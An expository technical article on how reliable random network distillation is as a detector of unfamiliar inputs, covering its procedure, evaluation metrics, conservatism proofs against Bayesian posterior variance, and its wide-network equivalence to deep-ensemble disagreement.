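# How reliable random network distillation is as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

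## What random network distillation computes, and what "unfamiliar" can mean

Random network distillation (RND) is a machine-learning technique that estimates how unfamiliar an input is, given a collection of earlier inputs. It uses two neural networks. The target network keeps its initial random parameters, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target network's outputs on the earlier inputs. The score for a new input is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, called the RND error. A larger error suggests that the input is less like the earlier ones. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique to make game-playing programs explore, and other researchers have since used it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

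Such detectors exist because a neural network returns an output for every input of the right format, however odd. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it gave 91% probability to whichever digit it chose. Engineers would like a second signal to warn them in these cases. RND could provide one without labels or examples of strange inputs, and it needs only one pass through two small networks for each new input. But its score measures how well one network copies another, and it takes further argument to conclude anything about the input, or about the system that has to act on it.

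### The procedure

Random network distillation starts with N known inputs x₁, …, x_N, such as photographs or camera frames from a robot's successful runs. The target network g has random parameters that stay fixed. It maps each input to K numbers, one per output head. These numbers have no meaning and serve only as prediction targets, which can be computed for any input by running g.

The predictor u usually has the same architecture or a similar one, with its own random starting parameters ϑ. Gradient descent, which changes parameters in small steps that reduce a loss, then fits the predictor to the target on the known inputs. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, use a squared loss, which written out over inputs and heads is

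$$\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(u_k(x_n;\vartheta)-g_k(x_n)\bigr)^2 .$$

After training, the predictor's parameters stay fixed too. A new input x goes through both networks, and its score is the squared difference averaged over the heads:

$$\epsilon^2(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(u_k(x;\vartheta)-g_k(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Some papers sum over the heads instead of averaging, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes the square root of the sum. Neither change affects which of two inputs scores higher for a given pair of networks.

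The user turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. A common choice is the value that 95% of known inputs score below. This threshold should be set on known inputs that were not used in training. The predictor was fitted to its training inputs, so its errors on them are lower than on new inputs of the same kind, and a threshold set on them would flag too many familiar inputs.

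A case small enough to solve by hand shows where the error comes from. Let each input be a pair of numbers (a, b), and let both networks be linear with one head: the target computes w₁a + w₂b and the predictor v₁a + v₂b. Suppose every known input has b = 0. Training then moves v₁ to w₁, but v₂ stays at its random starting value, because it has no effect on the loss. On a new input the RND error is

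$$(v_2-w_2)^2\,b^2 .$$

The error is zero along the whole line b = 0, even at a = 1,000 when no known input had a above 1. It grows with the square of b off the line. So the error reflects departures in the directions that training left undetermined, rather than distance to the nearest known input. Those directions depend on the architecture as well as the data. The error also depends on chance, because if the random draw puts v₂ close to w₂, the error is nearly zero off the line too.

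Using several output heads makes that kind of luck less likely. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) analyses the problem for kernel methods, which compare inputs through a fixed similarity function. It treats the score as a test of whether a point lies in the support of the training distribution, the region where the distribution can produce inputs. A single random target function can show zero error at a point outside the support because it happens to be insensitive to whatever sets that point apart. Averaging over many random functions helps because they are unlikely to all be insensitive to the same difference. In the linear example, K heads give K independent draws of (v₂ − w₂)², and their average is close to zero only if every draw is.

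### From exploration bonus to detector

Burda and colleagues proposed RND for a different use, reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent learns very little if random behaviour hardly ever reaches a reward. A long-standing remedy is to give the agent r = e + i at each step, where e is the reward from the environment and i is a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. When there are few states, the designer can count visits and set the bonus to 1/n or 1/√n for a state visited n times. Counting fails for game screens, which almost never repeat exactly, so Burda and colleagues used the RND error on the next screen as the bonus. They first rescaled the inputs, since a frozen target cannot adapt to the scale of the data. With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very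 sparse rewards.

Within a year, other researchers were using the error for purposes other than an exploration bonus. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, tested it as a detector of images from datasets not used in training. Wang and colleagues used it in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's recorded behaviour, to reward the program for staying close to that behaviour. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses the error to decide when a human or other expert should take over from the learning agent. Römer and colleagues built it into FIPER, a runtime monitor that watches a robot policy (the program that selects the robot's actions) and raises an alarm when it predicts failure. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate such monitors, includes FIPER among the current approaches.

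Errors last longer when random network distillation is used for detection than when it is used for exploration. An exploring agent keeps training the predictor on whatever it encounters, so an undeserved bonus leads to some wasted visits and then shrinks. A detector's predictor normally stops training before anyone relies on it, so if it gives some strange kind of input a low score, it will do so every time that kind of input appears.

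### Sources of prediction error

Prediction errors had served as exploration bonuses before RND. Usually the agent tried to predict its next observation from the current one and its own action. Agents of this type suffer from the "noisy-TV" problem: static on a television screen never becomes predictable, so an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can sit and watch it forever. To see what a better prediction problem would look like, Burda and colleagues sorted the causes of prediction error into four:

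1. Too little data: the predictor trained on few examples similar to this input.
2. A random target: the same input can have different right answers on different occasions.
3. A misspecified model: the input lacks information that the answer depends on, or the predictor belongs to a class of functions too limited to fit the target.
4. Imperfect training: a good predictor exists in the class, but the optimisation does not find it.

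The predictor's error is a useful sign of novelty only insofar as it comes from a lack of training data. A fixed, deterministic target gives each input one right answer, which removes error caused by randomness in the answers. Removing error from misspecification also requires a predictor that can represent the target, which it can if the two share an architecture. No information is missing, since both receive the same input. Römer and colleagues make their predictor slightly larger than the target as a precaution. Error from imperfect training remains in every version.

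OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a plain-language account by two of RND's inventors, leaves imperfect training off the list and calls RND immune to the noisy-TV problem. That is correct for randomness in the answer the predictor is trained to give, but randomness in the input can still keep the error high. Each frame of static is an image the predictor has not seen before, and the error on it falls only as far as training on other frames of static generalizes to it.

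All four entries explain why an error might be high, but not why it might be low on an unfamiliar input, which is often the more dangerous mistake for a detector. Burda and colleagues discuss this possibility as an objection, since a powerful enough optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, as the target itself would be such a predictor. They responded with an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which they trained the predictor on images of zeros mixed with images of one other digit. They varied the proportions, kept the total constant, and measured the error on new images of the second digit. The error was lower when the training set had more examples of that digit. Wang and colleagues likewise found that ordinary gradient descent does not make the predictor match the target everywhere.

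This answers the extreme form of the objection, but it is weaker evidence about detection than it looks, because it compares results for the same digit under different amounts of training data. A detector has to compare different kinds of input, such as a photograph of a house number and a photograph of a dog. The target's outputs may be easier to copy for one kind than for the other, even if the predictor has had little or no training on the easier kind.

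### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

Even if the score were dependable, we would still need to know what it measures. People who call an input unfamiliar may mean that it is rare in the training data, that it comes from a different distribution, that the task model (the classifier or robot policy the detector protects) lacks knowledge about it, or that the task model will get it wrong.

Outlier detection looks for rare inputs, meaning those in regions where the training distribution has low density, and every distribution has such regions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead looks for inputs that came from a different distribution. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) consider images drawn from a mixture of the training distribution P and a different distribution Q. The detector must decide whether each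 image came from P (in-distribution) or Q (OOD).

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density under P cannot settle whether an input came from P or Q, because the answer depends on the ratio of the two densities and Q is unknown. In one of their examples, P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. We can calculate that P's density at −3 is about 3,000 times Q's, so a detector that flagged this value as foreign because it is very rare under P would almost certainly be wrong. The value 1.5 is fairly common under P, but Q's density there is nearly three times as high.

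Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) defines it as uncertainty about a model's parameters given its training data, and it shrinks as the data grow. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, through noisy labels or overlapping classes, and more data do not reduce it. For example, a classifier that must choose one label will be uncertain about a photograph of both a desk and a lamp, however many photographs it has trained on. The usual tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty is a deep ensemble, in which several networks train on the same data from different random starting weights. Their disagreement on an input measures the uncertainty, and they agree where the data determine the answer. Much of RND's appeal as a substitute is that it avoids training, storing and running a whole ensemble.

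Epistemic uncertainty is not a test for OOD inputs either. Li and colleagues note that it goes to zero with unlimited in-distribution data, although inputs from other distributions still exist. It also depends on the task as well as the input, since a model needs fewer photographs to learn to tell day from night than to name breeds of dog. The plain RND error cannot reflect that difference, because the predictor is trained without labels, and relabelling every photograph for a new task would leave the errors unchanged. Römer and colleagues make the error depend partly on the task by giving both networks features from the robot policy's encoder instead of the raw camera image.

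For failure there is a definition that leaves distributions out altogether. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where Ω(x) is the true answer. In their example, a classifier labels 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly. On brightened copies of the same images its accuracy drops to 80.4% at the second of four brightness levels, 55.2% at the third and 37.9% at the fourth.

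If an OOD detector perfectly separated equal numbers of original images and second-level copies, four in five of its alarms would be for images that the classifier labels correctly. It would also miss about a quarter of the classifier's errors, the ones on the original images. The brightened copies are OOD by construction, but whether they are rare depends on how many bright photographs are in the training set, and the classifier has evidently learned enough to label most of them correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly treats OOD status as at best a rough proxy for model error.

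Rarity is the sense of "unfamiliar" closest to what RND computes, but it matches only loosely. In the kernel analysis by Wang and colleagues, a predictor that perfectly fits the whole training distribution has zero error on every input in its support, rare or common. On that account, rare inputs score higher than common ones only because data are finite and training is incomplete. The error can be read as the task model's lack of knowledge only if the predictor generalises in much the same way as the task model, which the procedure does not guarantee.

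### How researchers measure a detector

A typical test runs the detector on two sets of inputs, such as held-out images from the training dataset and images from another dataset, and checks how well the scores separate them. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

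The TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Random guessing gives 5%. Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass.

AUROC and TNR can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested one that relies on the classifier's own confidence, using CIFAR-10 as the training data and TinyImageNet crops as the OOD set. Its AUROC was 95.3%, which sounds close to perfect, but at the 95% threshold it still accepted 34.7% of the OOD images, a TNR of 65.3%.

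Both measures can also fall below chance. An AUROC of 30% means that the detector tends to rank foreign inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones. A TNR of 1% means that the detector flags foreign inputs less often than ordinary ones, so a flag is evidence that the input is ordinary.

The choice of the two sets determines what "unfamiliar" means, whichever of the two measures is used. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's confidence as the score on two problems with the same digit data. The AUROC was 97% for separating correctly classified digits from incorrectly classified ones, and 85% for separating digits from typeface letters.

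## Proofs that the error does not understate Bayesian uncertainty

The MNIST experiment left open whether the RND error could be too low on some kinds of unfamiliar input. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) compares the error with the uncertainty from Bayesian inference and proves that, on average, the error is never smaller. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be the true one, and conditions it on the data to get a posterior. The variance of the posterior at an input x measures how much the functions that remain plausible still differ at x.

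The idea appeared before the proof, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which built ensembles whose members are each the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random function. Training fits the sum to the labels, so the members agree on the training data and can differ elsewhere. For linear functions with Gaussian label noise, the members are exact samples from the posterior if training adds fresh noise to the labels and penalises weights for moving away from their prior values. Burda and colleagues pointed out that RND resembles the special case in which every label is zero. The trainable network then has to cancel the random function, and what remains is the copying error. For neural networks, the connection to a posterior was still only an analogy with the linear case.

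### Conservatism

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Suppose the target g is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, and let X stand for the training inputs. Given g's outputs on X, its output at a new input x has a normal distribution with a mean m(x) and the variance

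$$s^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

The first term is the variance before any data arrive, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Chen and Lam (2023) note in *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimization* that the formula does not contain the labels. A random target and a real task therefore have the same posterior variance if they share training inputs and a prior. This is why errors in copying the random target can carry information about uncertainty in the real task.

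Ciosek and colleagues call an uncertainty estimate conservative if it never falls below the posterior variance. For a predictor u trained on g's outputs, the expected squared error at x is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]=s^2(x)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u(x)-m(x))^2\bigr].$$

The second term is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative.

The proof splits the error around the posterior mean, u − g = (u − m) − (g − m), and squares it:

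$$(u-g)^2=(u-m)^2-2(u-m)(g-m)+(g-m)^2 .$$

We now hold g's training outputs fixed and average over the remaining randomness in g. The last term becomes s², by the definition of variance. The middle term vanishes because g − m averages to zero while u and m stay the same. The predictor's random starting weights do not change this, since they are independent of g. Averaging over the possible training outputs then gives the result.

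This argument holds for any predictor that receives no information about g except g's outputs on the training inputs. The predictor can be too small for the task, badly trained, or not a neural network at all.

The split does not require a normal distribution either. It still holds when the target comes from another random family, such as networks of ordinary width, with the posterior variance averaged over possible training outputs. That variance is easy to calculate for Gaussian processes.

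A bad predictor can make the second term very large. Suppose the kernel is the RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the training points are 0 and 1, and the predictor is the straight line through the two training outputs. At x = 0.5, the posterior variance is 0.030 and the expected error is 0.038. At x = 100, the posterior variance is 1, but the expected error is about 7,800 because the line continues at the same slope far beyond the training points.

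The error equals the Bayesian uncertainty only if the predictor outputs the posterior mean. Even very wide networks do not normally do this, because the kernel that governs their training differs from the one that describes the random target. Zanger and colleagues construct a special target that gives an exact match with a Bayesian posterior.

### Using a finite number of networks

The theorem concerns an average over all possible random targets, but a working detector has only one or a few. Even in the ideal case where the predictor equals the posterior mean, the squared error of a single output head is s² times the square of a standard normal variable. It therefore understates s² about 68% of the time, and falls below a hundredth of s² about 8% of the time. An average over ten independent heads still falls below half of s² about 11% of the time.

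A version of the guarantee holds for B independent pairs of target and predictor, at the cost of a safety margin. Let v be an upper bound on the variance of one pair's squared error at x, and let ē(x) be the average squared error over the pairs. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can stray far from its expected value, gives

$$\bar e(x)+\sqrt{\frac{v}{B\delta}}\;\ge\; s^2(x)$$

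with probability at least 1 − δ. A finite v exists if the predictor's outputs are bounded, since a normally distributed target has no trouble with large fourth powers. The pairs must also be independent, which is a stronger condition than having several heads on one network. Heads that share hidden layers are independent only in the limit of infinite width.

This margin is too large to be much use in practice. If the predictor equals the posterior mean, the variance of the squared error is 2s⁴. With ten pairs and δ = 5%, the margin is 2s², so the inequality would hold even if every measured error were zero. Reducing the margin to a tenth of s² would take 4,000 pairs. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a multiple of the measured spread between pairs in their practical method.

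### Concentration

A useless score can easily be conservative. If the predictor outputs zero for every input, its expected squared error is k(x, x), which is never below the posterior variance. Under the RBF kernel, this error equals 1 for every input, whether familiar or unfamiliar, and more data does not lower it.

The second theorem rules out such cases by adding conditions on the predictor. If the predictors are bounded and Lipschitz, and they fit the target on their training sets, the error goes to zero as those sets grow. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The theorem applies to inputs from the training distribution, because training points accumulate near them.

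A simplified version shows why the conditions suffice. Suppose the target is also Lipschitz, with constant L′, and the predictor matches it exactly on the training inputs. If the nearest training input is at distance d from x, then

$$|u(x)-g(x)|\le (L+L')\,d .$$

With both constants equal to 2 and a training input 0.01 away, the squared error is at most 0.0016. As more data are added, the nearest training input gets closer and the bound approaches zero. Chen and Lam similarly prove that a Lipschitz network that fits its data perfectly converges to the right value wherever data points accumulate.

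Here the predictor must be able to represent the target. A straight line, for example, cannot pass through a hundred points on a curve, so its error stays high on some familiar inputs however long it trains. This extra error does not undermine conservatism, because it only adds to the second term, but it makes a detector raise false alarms on familiar inputs.

The bound also weakens with distance from the training data. At d = 50 in the same example, it only limits the error to between 0 and 200. Fitting the training data well keeps the error low near those data, but the argument doesn't show that the error is high far from them.

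### Copied weights and a straight line

Burda and colleagues used an experiment to answer the worry that the predictor might reproduce the target everywhere. Conservatism provides a second answer, which depends on how the predictor came to match the target.

The theorem assumes that the predictor learns about the target only from the training outputs. It does not apply if a programmer starts the predictor from a copy of the target's weights, which makes the error zero everywhere. If training can recover random targets in general from the training outputs alone, the expected error is zero at every x. The posterior variance cannot exceed the expected error, so it is also zero, and the training data leave no Bayesian uncertainty about the target.

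Even if the error never understates Bayesian uncertainty, it can be zero far from the training data. Suppose the target is g(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, the predictor has the form vx + c, and the training points are x = 0 and x = 1. The target outputs 0.2 and 0.7 at these points, so training sets c to 0.2 and v to 0.5, and the predictor becomes identical to the target. At x = 100, both output 50.2. The RND error is therefore zero, although the input is 99 units from the nearest training point and the training points are only 1 unit apart.

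A Bayesian who assumes that the function is a straight line agrees with this score. Only one line passes through two given points, so no uncertainty remains about its value at 100. The general formula that Osband and colleagues use for linear regression gives the same result. If the slope and intercept have prior variance λ, the labels have noise variance σ², and the matrix A has a row (xₙ, 1) for each training point, the posterior covariance of the slope and intercept is

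$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}A^{\top}A+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}.$$

With the two training points and a very broad prior, the posterior variance of the line at x is σ²(2x² − 2x + 1). At x = 100 this is 19,801σ², which is zero if there is no noise.

The guarantee for standard RND covers only the noise-free posterior. If a real task had label noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01, the formula would give a posterior standard deviation of about 1.4 at x = 100. The RND error would still be zero, because the target's outputs contain no noise. To extend the guarantee to the noisy posterior, the engineer would have to add matching noise to the target's outputs during training.

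With an RBF kernel instead of the linear prior, the same two training points leave a posterior variance of 1 at x = 100, equal to the prior variance. Both calculations are correct given their priors, and they disagree because the linear prior excludes every function that bends after x = 1. If the real function does bend there, the linear prior gives a wrong prediction with zero variance. An RND error of zero would still count as conservative, because the theorem compares the error only with the posterior variance under the prior that the architecture implies.

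A detector sometimes succeeds for a reason outside the Bayesian account. If the target is the same linear function but the predictor returns the target's output at the nearest training point, the prediction at x = 100 is 0.7 and the squared error is about 2,450. The posterior variance under the linear prior is still zero, so this high score comes entirely from the predictor's poor extrapolation, which is slack in the theorem's bound.

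Chen and Lam exploit this kind of limitation in a related estimator, which also uses random functions but predicts by averaging the training points within a fixed radius. Where there are no training points within that radius, the predictor returns a constant, so it cannot cancel the random function. They prove that the uncertainty there stays positive if the random functions vary enough. In an ordinary neural network, training at one point can change the outputs at any distance.

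### The prior that an architecture implies

A very wide network with random weights behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends partly on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this fact to examine whether exact Bayesian uncertainty is high on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that it need not be, and give a thought experiment with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the data show which function is right, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs unlike any in the data.

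The RBF kernel suits a detector much better than the kernel of a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. The RBF kernel's prior variance is the same at every input, and each training point reduces the variance mainly nearby, so the posterior variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The ReLU kernel lacks both properties. Its prior variance depends on the size of the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between its values and the distance between inputs. When they trained ReLU networks on points from two concentric rings, the networks did not show the high uncertainty that a good detector would need in the empty centre and the gap between the rings.

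Choosing a prior that suits the task can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning compared a periodic kernel with an RBF kernel on data from a periodic function. The periodic kernel had the lower test error, 0.014 against 0.029, but its uncertainty no longer followed the density of the data. Like the linear prior, it allowed confident extrapolation far from the training data, which may be justified for the task.

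The two theorems would support a detector if the posterior variance s²(z) at an unfamiliar input z stayed above some positive number c as the training set grew. Neither theorem guarantees that such a c exists, and under the linear prior it does not. If it did exist, and z stayed some distance from all training points, conservatism would keep the expected error at z above c, while concentration would bring the error on familiar inputs down to zero. With enough data, familiar inputs would then score lower on average.

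Chen and Lam call the missing condition the sequential no-empty-ball property. It requires uncertainty to vanish at an input when data points close in on it, and to stay positive when they do not. They prove it for some Gaussian processes whose kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. The functions must also be rough enough, meaning that their high frequencies do not fade too quickly. Matérn kernels, a common family, satisfy this roughness condition, but the RBF kernel does not, because its functions are so smooth that their exact values on any small interval determine them everywhere. The proof also does not cover the ReLU kernel, which depends on more than the difference between inputs. The good image results that Ciosek and colleagues report therefore do not follow from their theorems and are separate evidence.

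Even the exact posterior variance can be higher for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one. D'Angelo and Henning calculated it for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit. A new image of one of those digits had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit image and the least uncertain clothing image, so the comparison shows that such reversals occur but not how often.

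In D'Angelo and Henning's tests, the ReLU kernel's AUROC, averaged over five pairs of digits, was 99.5% for separating familiar digits from clothing and 88.4% for separating them from the other eight digits. Despite its closer link to data density, the RBF kernel scored between 89.3% and 99.0% on clothing, depending on the distance over which it treated images as similar. D'Angelo and Henning attribute its errors to measuring distance pixel by pixel, which places some unfamiliar images closer to the training set than some new images of the familiar digits.

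## The wide-network limit, where the error equals ensemble disagreement

Conservatism puts a lower limit on the average RND error, but the error can be far above that limit. For very wide networks, Zanger and colleagues calculated the full distribution of the error. The average squared error is twice the variance of a deep ensemble trained on the same inputs. This is the best theoretical reason for using RND instead of an ensemble to save compute, since training one network then gives the same information as training many. It also means RND shares the weaknesses of ensembles, to the extent that real networks behave like infinitely wide ones.

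### Two kernels

The calculation needs one kernel for the network's random start and another for how it learns. The starting kernel κ is the covariance between the untrained network's outputs at two inputs, taken over the random draw of its weights θ₀:

$$\kappa(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x;\theta_0)\,f(x';\theta_0)\bigr].$$

This is the kernel of the Gaussian process that describes a very wide random network. The neural tangent kernel Θ describes learning, and is the dot product of the network's gradients at the two inputs:

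$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{j}\frac{\partial f(x;\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x';\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Here j runs over the network's parameters, and a gradient lists how much the output changes when each of them changes slightly. Suppose gradient descent takes one small step of size η to bring the output at x′ closer to its label y′. The step moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient at x′, so the output at x changes by about

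$$-\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr).$$

Training on x′ changes the output at x a lot if Θ(x, x′) is large, and not at all if it is zero.

In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random draw of the weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that both effects disappear as the layers get wider. The dot product then sums over so many weights that the randomness averages out, and each weight moves so little that the gradients stay at their initial values. This makes it possible to solve for the result of training exactly.

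The final layer's share of Θ equals κ, and the earlier layers add another term. For example, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases can be scaled so that κ(x, x) = 1 for inputs of a certain length. For two such inputs at right angles, κ and Θ are both 1/π, or about 0.318. For an input paired with itself, κ is 1 and Θ is 2. Relative to its value for identical inputs, Θ is therefore half as large as κ for the pair at right angles.

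### The error after training

The case of a single training input x₁ shows how training changes the error. Write ε for the difference u − g between predictor and target. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the error at x₁ shrinks exponentially at the rate Θ(x₁, x₁). Meanwhile the error at another input x changes at a rate of −Θ(x, x₁) times the remaining error at x₁. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

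$$\epsilon_\infty(x)=\epsilon_0(x)-\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\,\epsilon_0(x_1),$$

where the subscripts 0 and ∞ mark the start and end of training. Training therefore subtracts a share of the starting error at x₁ from the starting error at x. At x₁ itself the share is 1, so the error falls to zero. At an input that Θ treats as unrelated to x₁ the share is 0, and the error stays exactly where the random start put it.

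With N training inputs X, a row of N weights replaces the single share:

$$a(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1},\qquad \epsilon_\infty(x)=\epsilon_0(x)-a(x)\,\epsilon_0(X).$$

Adding g(x) to both sides gives the trained predictor:

$$u_\infty(x)=u_0(x)+a(x)\bigl(g(X)-u_0(X)\bigr).$$

This is kernel regression. The trained predictor is its initial random function plus a weighted sum of the corrections needed at the training inputs, where Θ determines the weights. The solution requires the matrix Θ(X, X) to be invertible.

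The distribution of the error now follows from the distribution of its starting values. Before training, u₀ and g are independent draws from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel κ. Their difference is also a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the sum κ + κ = 2κ. The final error is a linear combination of starting errors, so it has a normal distribution too. Its mean is zero, and its variance is 2V(x), where

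$$V(x)=\kappa(x,x)-2\,a(x)\,\kappa(X,x)+a(x)\,\kappa(X,X)\,a(x)^{\top}.$$

### Twice the ensemble variance

The same formula for training applies to a member f of a deep ensemble, with the task's labels Y in place of the target's outputs:

$$f_\infty(x)=a(x)\,Y+\bigl[f_0(x)-a(x)\,f_0(X)\bigr].$$

The term a(x)Y is the same for every member, because they share the data and the kernel Θ. Members differ only in the bracket, which depends on their random starts and has variance V(x). Since the RND error has mean zero and variance 2V(x),

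$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\epsilon_\infty^2(x)\bigr]=2\,V(x).$$

The factor of two appears because RND compares two random functions. In this limit, the difference between predictor and target has the same distribution as the difference between two independently trained ensemble members, even though the target is never trained. Zanger and colleagues leave the factor out of their preprint's formula for the expected error but include it in the theorem for networks with several output heads.

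For a detector, the factor of two usually doesn't matter, because doubling every score leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. But using the square root of the error as an error bar on the task model's output would make the bar about 41% too wide. The factor disappears if the predictor's output is zero everywhere at the start of training, because the predictor then adds no randomness of its own and the expected error equals V(x). One way to arrange this is to subtract the predictor's initial output from its current output throughout training.

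For example, suppose the two kernels are equal, every input has variance 1, and there is one training input. If the similarity between the new input and the training input is ρ, V reduces to 1 − ρ². At a similarity of 0.9, the ensemble variance is 0.19 and the expected RND error is 0.38. At a similarity of 0, the variance is 1 and the expected error is 2.

When the kernels are equal, V(x) is also the Bayesian posterior variance. The predictor's expected error is still twice V(x), because the remaining effect of its random initialization adds as much variance as the uncertainty about the target does.

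With unequal kernels, V(x) is at least as large as the posterior variance under κ, because the Bayesian weights minimize V(x). So for infinitely wide networks of the same architecture, the expected RND error is at least twice the posterior variance. In the ReLU example with one training input and a new input at right angles to it, the posterior variance is 0.899, the ensemble variance is 0.924 and the expected RND error is 1.85.

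### The number of output heads

These results are averages over random initializations, but a user normally trains a single predictor. Giving that predictor several output heads can provide the averaging if the heads' errors are independent. Zanger and colleagues prove that the errors of heads with shared hidden layers are independent in the infinite-width limit, at initialization and throughout training. Each head has its own random final weights, and the neural tangent kernel between different heads is zero, so training one head does not affect another.

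With K heads, half the average squared error is therefore an average of K independent squared normal variables, each with mean V(x). It follows a scaled chi-squared distribution:

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\epsilon_k^2(x)\;\sim\;\frac{V(x)}{K}\,\chi^2(K).$$

An ensemble of K + 1 networks gives exactly the same distribution when we estimate its variance in the usual way, dividing the sum of squared deviations by K. The extra network is needed because we have to estimate the ensemble's mean, which uses up one degree of freedom, whereas the mean of the RND errors is known to be zero.

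The formula also tells us how noisy the score is. A chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom has mean K and variance 2K, so the standard deviation of the score, as a fraction of its mean, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2K}}{K}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}.$$

| Output heads | Equivalent ensemble | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 networks | 141% |
| 4 | 5 networks | 71% |
| 32 | 33 networks | 25% |
| 512 | 513 networks | 6% |

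This noise can make a detector rank two inputs in the wrong order. In the example with equal kernels, one input might have a similarity of 0.9 to the training input and another a similarity of 0. If these two inputs are also unrelated to each other, a detector with one head gives the more familiar one the higher score 26% of the time. With ten heads, this happens about 0.7% of the time.

Extra heads take much less compute than extra networks, since they add only output weights. But they only make the estimate of V(x) more precise. If V(x) itself is low for some type of unfamiliar input, a detector with 512 heads will reliably give that input a low score.

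### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Ordinary RND and ensembles do not match a Bayesian posterior, because κ governs their random initialization while Θ governs their training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) fixed this for ensembles by adding an untrainable random function to each member. Zanger and colleagues adapted the method to RND by changing the target.

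The formula for the error's variance simplifies if the kernel of the starting error, which is 2κ in ordinary RND, equals Θ. The three terms then combine into

$$\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ. The predictor's random start already contributes κ, the final layer's share of Θ. The new target therefore has to contribute the share that comes from the earlier layers.

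To build it, one takes the gradient of the predictor's starting output with respect to every weight and bias before the final layer. Each entry is multiplied by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, and the target's output is the sum:

$$\tilde g(x)=\nabla_{\vartheta_0}u(x;\vartheta_0)^{\top}\psi^{*}.$$

Here ϑ₀ is the predictor's starting parameters, and ψ* is the list of random numbers, with zeros for the final layer's parameters. The covariance of this target at two inputs is the dot product of their earlier-layer gradients, as required. The target reuses the predictor's starting weights, but the random multipliers are independent of those weights and have mean zero, so the two starting functions are still independent in the limit. Standard machine-learning libraries can compute the sum efficiently without storing the whole gradient.

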